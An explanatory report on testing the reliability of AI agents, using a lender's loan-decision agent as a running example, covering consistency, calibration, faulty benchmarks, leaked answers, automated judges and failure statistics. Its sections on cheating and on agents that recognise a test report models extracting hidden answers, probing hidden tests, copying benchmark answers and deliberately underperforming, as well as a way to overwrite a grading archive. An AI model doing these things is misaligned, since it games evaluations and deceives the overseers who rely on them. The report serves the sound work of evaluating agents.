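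Even the four most accurate agents gave mixed results on some tasks, scoring between 0.81 and 0.87 for consistency of outcomes. An agent would score 0.85 if, on about a quarter of tasks, one run in five disagreed with the rest. All 15 agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

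Newer models are better calibrated, and Anthropic's Claude models did especially well. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.80 on calibration but only 0.54 on discrimination, which is little better than guessing and below the least accurate agent's 0.57. On τ-bench, excluding the tasks on which an agent was least confident noticeably improved accuracy only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. A lender that planned to let its agent decide alone when confident would first have to check that the agent's confidence distinguished correct decisions from incorrect ones on loan applications.

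Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy the most, by about 14% on average across the tracker's 15 agents, compared with about 5% when the interfaces changed and 3% when tools failed. The effect of rewording was larger on GAIA than on τ-bench, where an agent has fewer ways to go wrong after a slight misreading.

The experiment's design may explain part of this contrast. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the software that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times before it passes an error to the agent. If the code ran as published, these retries removed about 90% of the faults, and only about 2% of tool calls returned an error to the agent. The high scores for tool faults are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would cope if the credit bureau stayed offline all afternoon.

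The newest models broke the fewest rules. Compliance (the share of tasks without a violation) ranged from 67% to 99% in the tracker. Every model's most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. High-severity violations were rare, but an agent with 98% compliance would still break a rule in 800 of the lender's applications each year.

### How strong the evidence is

The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the researchers built the reliability score. An agent that solved no tasks would have an accuracy of zero but could still get a perfect score for consistency. The tracker's least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scored 0.80 for consistency of outcomes because it failed so regularly. The reliability score therefore starts high and has less room to rise, so some of its slow growth is to be expected.

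The score is also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intended. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would have a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The tracker lists two agents with about 79% accuracy, and both scored 0.80 for predictability. They would have scored 0.79 by always reporting 100% confidence and 0.83 by always reporting 79%. The six most accurate agents in the tracker also have the six highest overall reliability scores, so it would be wrong to conclude that capability and reliability are unrelated. The separate results for consistency and discrimination are better evidence that capable agents remain unreliable than the combined score is.

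On PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, a reviewer of an earlier version of the paper questioned the equal weights in the average. The reviewer argued that a financial firm would care far more about broken rules than about variable costs, and asked for guidance on choosing weights. The reviewer also noted that some of the 12 measures may overlap and so count the same quality twice. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choices are subjective and advise users to look at the measures that matter for their own application. That seems the right way to use the results, since a lender doesn't need a single score that combines wrong decisions with variable computing costs.

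The tests were narrow. τ-bench contributed only 26 tasks, so a single task changes an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points. Five runs per task can reveal frequent inconsistency but would usually miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. GPT-4o, which can make mistakes, judged whether agents had broken rules. The temperature setting probably made agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use, where developers often choose a higher temperature to improve accuracy.

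Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, although a different one can change results substantially. Princeton University's *HAL*, a public ranking of agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on the CORE-Bench benchmark when the team replaced its own scaffold with one based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some of the gain came from corrections to the grading. The comparison measured accuracy, but a scaffold that checks results and retries failed steps could plausibly also improve consistency. The lender should test the complete agent it plans to use, since results for the underlying model may not carry over.

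### Evidence from other tests

In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment on three other benchmarks, which cover software repair, data transformation and tool calls. They tested two agents, Codex running GPT-5-mini and OpenHands running Kimi-K2, with three trials for each version of a task. Both agents were again more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On one altered version of the software tasks, Codex's consistency score was 0.97 for the mix of actions and 0.58 for their order.

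Unlike Rabanser and colleagues, Raj and colleagues found that agents' outcomes stayed fairly consistent when the instructions were reworded, with scores between 0.75 and 0.90. Changes to the tools and data did more harm. In the tool-call test, switching the data format from JSON to XML cut OpenHands' accuracy to 0.1%. The model chose suitable calls but wrote them in broken XML, and identical calls worked in JSON. In the software test, OpenHands' accuracy fell to 25% when the researchers moved the description of each problem to a separate system that the agent had to query.

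The two teams changed different things, which may explain the disagreement. Rabanser and colleagues mainly altered names, dates and layouts, and they acknowledge that this covers only a small part of what agents encounter in use. Raj and colleagues changed the format an agent had to write in and where it had to look for its task. The teams also tested different models. Neither ranking is likely to hold for every agent, so the lender should test the changes it expects, such as a new data format from the credit bureau.

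Raj and colleagues also looked at when runs diverge. Early differences may mean only that an agent gathered information in a different order, while late ones are more likely to affect the result. On data tasks with reordered columns, the differences between Codex's runs occurred on average about a fifth of the way through, and those between OpenHands' runs about halfway. The lender could likewise worry little about whether its agent opens the payslip or the tax return first, and much more about runs that agree on an applicant's income but then recommend different decisions.

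Agents have also scored low on office work. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5, the share of tasks solved on all five runs, for 18 models on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 52%. Several other GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s, and most of the rest were in the teens or below. Toloka sells services to AI developers and ran the study itself, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence. Still, the result fits the pattern on GAIA and τ-bench, where agents often failed to repeat a success.

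None of these experiments measures how an agent would handle loans, medical treatment or benefit claims. τ-bench comes closest, because its agents apply written rules to individual customers and move money. But an airline's refund policy is much simpler than lending law, and a wrong decision cannot harm the simulated customers. The PREreview reviewer also argued that health care, law and finance have stricter requirements and their own kinds of failure.

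### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a capable agent is guaranteed to be reliable only if it is perfectly accurate, so they disagree with critics who see no need to measure reliability separately. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, and it can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Below perfect accuracy, researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether an agent's failures follow a pattern or whether a small change in wording would cause more of them. Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to keep designing harder tests as models improve.

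If an agent's average success rate is a and its runs are independent, pass^k must lie between a^k and a. The erratic agent has the lowest possible value, a^k, and the steady agent has the highest, a.

| Average success | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

We can infer very little about an agent's consistency from an average accuracy of 80%, but almost everything from an average of 99.9%. At that higher level, the critics are nearly right about consistency but less right about safety, because the few remaining failures could still be harmless or disastrous.

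Current agents are far from that level on difficult professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests them on 122 long tasks from 55 fields. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. But whether the critics' argument applies depends on the job, because institutions can choose much easier tasks. An agent that only copies income figures from standard payslips might already come close to 99.9%.

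The lender could run its agent eight times on each of 500 past applications for which it knows the right decision. Suppose the agent is right every time on 400 of them, wrong every time on 60 and inconsistent on the other 40. Its pass^8 would be 80%, but the breakdown would be more useful. Underwriters could read the 60 files for common features, perhaps fortnightly payslips or income from self-employment, and keep similar applications away from the agent. Running the agent twice on each new application would expose some of the inconsistent cases. The lender could also compare the agent's stated confidence on the 60 files with its confidence on the 400. If the two were similar, the lender could not use low confidence to decide which applications to send to an underwriter.

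## Checks of the tests: wrong answer keys, leaked answers and agents that recognise a test

The lender's trial on 500 past applications works only if the lender's record of the right decisions is correct. On 60 of those applications, the agent disagreed with the record in all eight runs. If an underwriter misjudged some of the 60, the agent may have been right about them. Public benchmarks have the same weakness, and several others that can raise or lower a score.

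### Wrong answer keys

Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had found errors in them. Accuracy was higher on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set, and calibration improved more than any other aspect of reliability. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if a faulty answer key marks it wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, perhaps because a faulty key can reject the same correct answer on every run.

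*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 of the same 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two teams agreed on 20 faulty tasks and disagreed on nine others.

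*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such error in τ²-bench, a later version of the test. A simulated customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly reported $708. It had also taken every expected action correctly, but the grading program failed it because the answer key required the figure 1,628, which included the cancelled reservations.

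Kirgis and colleagues' automated search looked only at failed runs, so it could find answer keys that wrongly failed an agent but not keys that wrongly passed one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports many keys that wrongly pass agents. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer requests something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Such an agent would score 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. *Veritas* (2026) reports the same problem in 24 airline tasks of τ²-bench.

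Expert review does not remove all such errors. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and an agent has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name.

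Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The best published score had reached 80.9% by then, so faulty problems could account for most of the remaining failures. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a review by engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken and withdraws the recommendation to use the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post describing a separate audit by one person, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This figure excludes tasks that are too easy to pass, which OpenAI counted as broken.

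If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% means the model passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that accept an incomplete fix. For others, the model may already have had information about what the hidden tests required.

### Leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects, which developers also use to train language models. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description did not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the project's release notes.

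OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID number alone. A high score on such tasks may reflect memory, which would not help an agent with a new problem.

Agents can also find answers during a test. When Princeton University's team audited its set-up for GAIA, it found three ways this could happen. The agent was supposed to see only one part of a file that also contained the correct answer, but it had access to the folder where the whole file was stored, so the team removed the answer from the file. The locations of attached documents contained the name "GAIA", so the agent could tell which test it was taking, and the team removed the name. The agent also needed the web for many questions, and in many cases it went straight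 to a site that hosted the answers. The team blocked common sites of this kind, but it could block only the ones it knew about.

The same audit found faults that had lowered scores. For example, the agent had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing.

Some tests allow an agent to rewrite the grading. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could, without the password, replace the archive's contents with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

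The lender could easily leak answers in its own trial. The folder for a past application may contain the underwriter's notes, the refusal letter or a record of missed payments. An agent that can read the whole folder could copy the decision from these records, which will not exist for a new application.

### A wrong formula

Researchers can miscalculate a score even when the tasks are sound and no answers have leaked. The first version of Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure gave zero to every task on which an agent had mixed results.

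Suppose an agent succeeds on four of five runs, so its success rate p is 0.8. The variance of its results is p(1 − p), or 0.16. The original formula used a version of variance meant for estimating the spread in a larger population from a small sample. With five runs, this version is 5/4 as large, or 0.20. The formula divided 0.20 by 0.16, the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1:

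1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25

The software then raised the negative score to 0. It did the same for any mix of successes and failures, so the measure equalled the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

The corrected formula uses the variance of the actual runs and divides it by 0.25, the largest variance at any success rate:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

Four successes in five now score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. The mistake had made agents look less consistent than they were, which favoured the researchers' argument. Four readers of the preprint independently spotted the mistake. A buyer who receives only a supplier's final score cannot spot such mistakes.

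### How to count cheating

Sometimes a score depends on a choice with no clearly right answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

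METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill from the one being tested. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. All three also depend on how much cheating METR detected, because a run with undetected cheating counts as an ordinary success.

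For a lender, the standard method is the safest of the three, because an agent that breaks the rules has failed even if its answer is right. The lender should choose the method before the trial and ask for the number of cheating runs as well as the score. An agent that looks for hidden answers in a test may also, in live work, use access it should not have.

### Automated judges

Reading the record of a long run is slow, so researchers often have a language model judge whether the agent succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such judges on web tasks, including some in business software, by comparing their verdicts on 1,302 runs with labels from six experts.

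No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge marked successful were failures according to the experts. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, identified 83% of the real successes. The benchmarks' own grading programs had a precision of 84% but identified only 56% of successes, often because an agent had reached the goal in a way that the rules did not cover. The experts were not perfectly consistent either, as a second expert who labelled some of the runs agreed with the first on 89% of them.

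The judges in that experiment were much worse at noticing side effects, meaning unnecessary actions that could do unintended harm. Only about 7% of the warnings from a judge based on GPT-4o mini were correct. It is common for few warnings to be correct when the problem is rare. Suppose the lender's agent breaks a rule in one application in 1,000, and a judge catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of clean applications. Over a year of 40,000 applications, the judge would catch 36 of the 40 violations and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

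These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the faulty tasks in τ-bench. GPT-5 found 92% of the tasks that the researchers considered faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, but 34% and 27% of the tasks the models flagged were sound. At that accuracy, a judge is useful for choosing which records a person should read but cannot replace that person's review.

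Judges do better when they only have to compare an answer with a known correct one. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini, given the correct answers, agreed with people on 48 of 50 results. Judging a whole trajectory is harder. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) explains that a judge of computer-use agents may have to follow hundreds of steps, each depending on the ones before it.

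*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rate can also depend on the trajectories it reads, so researchers cannot in general apply a rate measured on one agent to another. The paper recommends having people check a random sample of each agent's runs. Its argument is mathematical, and the recommended check still needs a trial with real judges. If a supplier validated its judge on an older agent, the lender should ask for a new check on the agent it is buying.

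### Agents that recognise a test

Tests before deployment are informative only if an agent behaves the same way once deployed. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

Researchers can look for the ability to recognise a test in the numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using those numbers. At the best point in each of the six models, the probe had more than a 70% chance of scoring a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detected tests better, in a range of models that included Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Neither result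 establishes that models behave differently when they detect a test.

Some models produce text stating that they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often identified their exact purpose. METR observed substantial awareness of being tested in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not publish how often it occurred.

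Recognising a test also seems to have changed what some models did. Kirgis and colleagues describe web agents that noted in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and then copied the answers. When GPT-5.2 added the setting it remembered from the release notes, it reasoned that hidden tests would check for it. Recognition can also lower a score. In tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly. In another case, it answered honestly, and only its reasoning showed that it had considered underperforming.

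A lender cannot tell from these individual cases how often its own agent would behave differently in a test. Such a difference is probably more likely with misconduct than with mistakes. An agent that misreads fortnightly payslips because it does not understand them will do so whether or not it recognises the test, but one that would otherwise email an applicant's employer might refrain if it inferred that somebody was watching.

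Good behaviour in a test is therefore hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might be more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

The lender can make its trial harder to recognise by using real files and removing obvious signs, such as applicants named "Test User". It can't be sure this will work, so it still needs to limit the agent's permissions.

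### Checks a buyer can demand

Zhu and colleagues turned the known faults into a checklist for people who build or use agent benchmarks. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven, faulty grading in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. A lender can use the same ideas to examine a supplier's test.

The easiest check is to score an agent that does nothing. The lender should also score a program that approves every application. If 70% of past applicants received a loan, that program would be right 70% of the time, and a supplier's claim of 75% would be only five percentage points better. It is also useful to test an agent that lists every possible answer, because some grading programs only check whether the correct words appear somewhere in the response. The supplier should then check that a known correct solution passes. *Veritas* reports that the reference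 solutions failed their own tests on 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, and attributes these failures to faults in its own test setup.

The lender's underwriters should also grade a sample of the runs by hand before seeing the supplier's grades. The sample should include both passes and failures, because reviewing only failures would miss work that the test should have rejected. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. Similarly, an agent might correctly refuse a loan but give the applicant the wrong reason.

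To look for shortcuts, the lender needs complete logs, including the agent's instructions, every tool call and the grading. Kirgis and colleagues advise starting with a broad question, reading some of the logs, and then writing precise criteria that a language model can apply to the rest. Criteria for finding rare and serious actions should be broad enough to miss few of them, because a person can discard the false alarms.

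Such a search can reveal differences between agents that their scores don't show. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An applicant who has just been refused a loan may press the lender's agent in the same way.

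Critics object that using a language model to read logs brings back the problem of unreliable judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task. This is plausible, but their τ-bench check produced false alarms, which is a good reason for people to confirm whatever the model finds.

Finally, the lender should test the agent on private tasks drawn from its past applications. A supplier cannot tune its agent to files it has never seen, and a model is unlikely to have learned their answers in training. Two underwriters could decide each case without seeing the original decision, to avoid repeating old mistakes in the answer key. The lender should keep their decisions where the agent cannot reach them, and its contract should forbid the supplier and the model's developer from training on the files.

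Private tasks also need upkeep. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied partly on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section, which understated one agent's success rate by 28 percentage points. If the lender changes its income rules, an answer key based on the old rules will mark some correct decisions as wrong.

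## Statistics: how many clean trials show that failure is rare

Suppose the lender corrects its answer key, runs the agent once on each of the 500 past applications and finds no serious failure. The agent's failure rate could still be 0.6%, or about 240 serious failures a year. A set of clean trials shows only that failures are probably rarer than some limit, which depends on the number of trials.

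### The zero-failure formula

If the agent has a serious failure on a share p of applications, it handles n independent applications without one with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails on 1% of applications has a 37% chance of getting through 100 without failing, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence against that rate. The chance drops below 5% at 299 trials. Statisticians would then claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the number of clean trials needed for any claimed rate:

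n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, n clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Claimed failure rate | Failures a year at the lender | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 299 | about 474 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
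| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The lender receives 2,995 applications in about 19 working days and 29,956 in nine months. It decides separately how low a failure rate it needs.

The last column comes from the chance of at most one failure, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), which falls to 5% when n is about 4.74/p. A single failure therefore raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

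A test that allows no failures often rejects good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 applications has one-tenth of the failure rate allowed by a 1 in 1,000 limit, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. It would have a 92% chance of passing a test of 4,740 trials that allows one failure. The lender has to choose between these tests in advance. If it chooses the test that allows no failures, sees one and keeps extending the trial until the result looks acceptable, it gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

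A 95% confidence level also doesn't mean the claim has a 95% chance of being true. If 20 suppliers each offered an agent that had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 applications, about one agent would still complete 2,995 trials without a failure. A supplier can exploit this by testing many versions and reporting only the one that had no failures.

### Why repeated runs count for less

The formula requires independent trials. Ten runs of one application are not independent, because an agent that reads a payslip correctly once will probably read it correctly again. Repeated runs help measure consistency, as pass^k does, but they are weak evidence about applications outside the test.

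Statisticians describe the overlap with a within-task correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the runs of a task are as independent as runs of different tasks, and 1 if all runs of a task give the same result. With m runs per task, the total number of runs is worth only

total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the lender runs 300 applications ten times each and assumes a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 5.5, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent runs. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.55%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent runs. Repeating each application more often hardly helps, since even 100 runs each, or 30,000 in total, would be equivalent to only about 594 independent runs.

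A lender has to assume a value for the correlation, because a trial in which every run succeeds can't show whether failures cluster. A cautious lender would set it to 1 and count only the 300 applications, which gives a limit of 1%. The statistical tests that Raj and colleagues propose for agents follow the same logic. They hold the number of repeats fixed and estimate uncertainty from differences between tasks, so precision improves as the number of distinct tasks grows.

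Different applications can also fail together. One employer's unusual payslip could mislead the agent about everyone who works there, and a fault at the credit bureau could cause errors in a whole afternoon's applications. Pan and colleagues found such clustering in self-driving car records. Waymo's monthly counts of disengagements varied about twice as much as independent events would. Its disengagement rate seemed to be falling slightly, but after allowing for the extra variation, the researchers could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

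### The limits of testing alone

Aircraft software engineers met this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system exactly at that limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

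Butler and Finelli also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. They applied this method to six experimental programs. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take 16 days. They thought this exception was of little use for aircraft, whose control software handles ten or more inputs a second. It is more relevant to a lender, which can run its agent on thousands of old files at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. If an underwriter needs ten minutes per file, checking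 29,956 files would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics to estimate the chance that a system will keep working after a period without failure. Bayesian statistics starts from a stated belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If an observer knows only that the system has run without failure for time t₀, the chance that it will run without failure for a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again.

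For the lender, 3,000 clean applications would give a 50% chance that the next 3,000 are also clean, but only a 7% chance of a clean year of 40,000 applications. This is consistent with the earlier claim of 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, because even an agent well below that rate could have several serious failures a year.

Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. The answer depends on what the test has to show, and their formulas also apply to the lender's agent:

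| What the test must show | Miles, against 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Loan applications, against 1 serious failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, if no failures occur | 275 million | 2,995 |
| The actual rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | about 96,000 |
| The rate is 20% below the benchmark, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | about 124,000 |

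A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years for the first result and 500 years for the last. The lender would need more than three years of applications to show that its agent fails 20% less often than underwriters who fail once in 1,000 applications. If the agent were only 5% better, the lender would need nearly 20 times as many applications. Kalra and Paddock add that the human benchmark changes over time. The American traffic death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 rate they used.

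These results rule out extreme claims, but the lender's needs are more modest. To claim one failure in a million, it would need 3 million clean applications, or 75 years of its business, but it could support a claim of 1 in 1,000 within a month. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. He defended it where it is feasible, and argued that merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

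### Getting more from fewer trials

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) replied to Kalra and Paddock that testers could count crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are much more frequent. He read from their graph that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016), in a reply under the same title, added that the cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

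The lender could similarly count misread incomes, which are more common than wrongly refused loans. This count would track wrong refusals only if the share of misread incomes that lead to them stayed the same. A new model might make fewer small mistakes and more large ones, so the count would fall while the harm grew.

**Using earlier evidence.** With Bayesian statistics, the lender can combine its trial with what it already knows about the agent. Conservative Bayesian methods ask for one limited statement of belief and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that the agent fails on no more than 1 application in 10,000. If that belief is right, the lender assumes a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. If it is wrong, the lender assumes a rate just above 1 in 1,000, since that is the unacceptable rate that a trial is least likely to expose. After n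 clean trials, the probability that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 is at least

0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

The probability that the claim is true reaches 95% after 830 clean trials, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure formula. If the earlier evidence supported only a 50% probability, the lender would need about 3,270 clean trials. This is more than the formula requires because a 95% probability that the claim is true is a different standard from 95% confidence.

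The saving therefore depends on the 90%, which is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. Assuming no prior knowledge of how often the method succeeds, they put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. For a supplier with ten earlier agents to reach 90% this way, someone would have to show that each of those agents failed no more than once in 10,000 cases. The new agent would also have to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even expensive analyses in support of very low accident rates are often wrong.

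**Stress testing.** Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on conditions that make failure more likely, such as corrupted memory or faulty tools. Suppose 2% of the lender's applicants are paid fortnightly. A random sample of 1,000 applications would include only about 20 of them, but the lender could test 1,000 fortnightly-paid applications instead. If none produced a serious failure, the failure rate in this group would be below about 0.3%, or at most two or three serious failures a year among these applicants.

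The calculation works because the lender knows how common fortnightly payslips are. It doesn't know how common an unfamiliar combination is, such as a scanned tax return, a change of surname and a slow reply from the credit bureau. Littlewood and Strigini objected to stress testing for this reason. An engineer can overload a bridge and infer that it will carry normal traffic, but software fails on particular combinations of events, so there is no single kind of stress to increase. They considered stress tests mainly a way to find bugs. Pan and colleagues also use them to check that an institution can detect and contain a failure, which doesn't require knowing how often it happens.

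A question that produces a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one in 1% of runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability of a dangerous answer for every question in a small test, which gives more information than a single answer to each. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise predictably as the number of questions grows. If a question with probability q is given the score −ln(−ln q), the highest score among n questions rises roughly in a straight line with ln n. The paper fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to forecast the highest probability in a larger set of questions.

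Most of their tests used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. They also forecast how often models given different instructions would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions.

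The method assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions and that users do not adapt to the model's answers. The researchers checked it only on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, and real ones can be far larger. The method also needs near misses. If an agent misreads every fortnightly payslip but no monthly ones, each application's probability of failure is either 1 or 0. A small test without a fortnightly payslip would show only zeros, leaving no trend to extrapolate. A forecast could warn the lender of a problem that its trial has not yet produced, but a tenfold error is the difference between four serious failures a year and 40.

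### Hostile users

Random trials measure how often an agent fails in ordinary cases, but a hostile user does not choose cases at random. If one possible document in a million would make the agent approve a bad loan, the lender would probably never find it by sampling. A fraudster who finds it can submit it every time, so a failure rate of one in a million for ordinary applicants places no limit on the rate for fraudsters.

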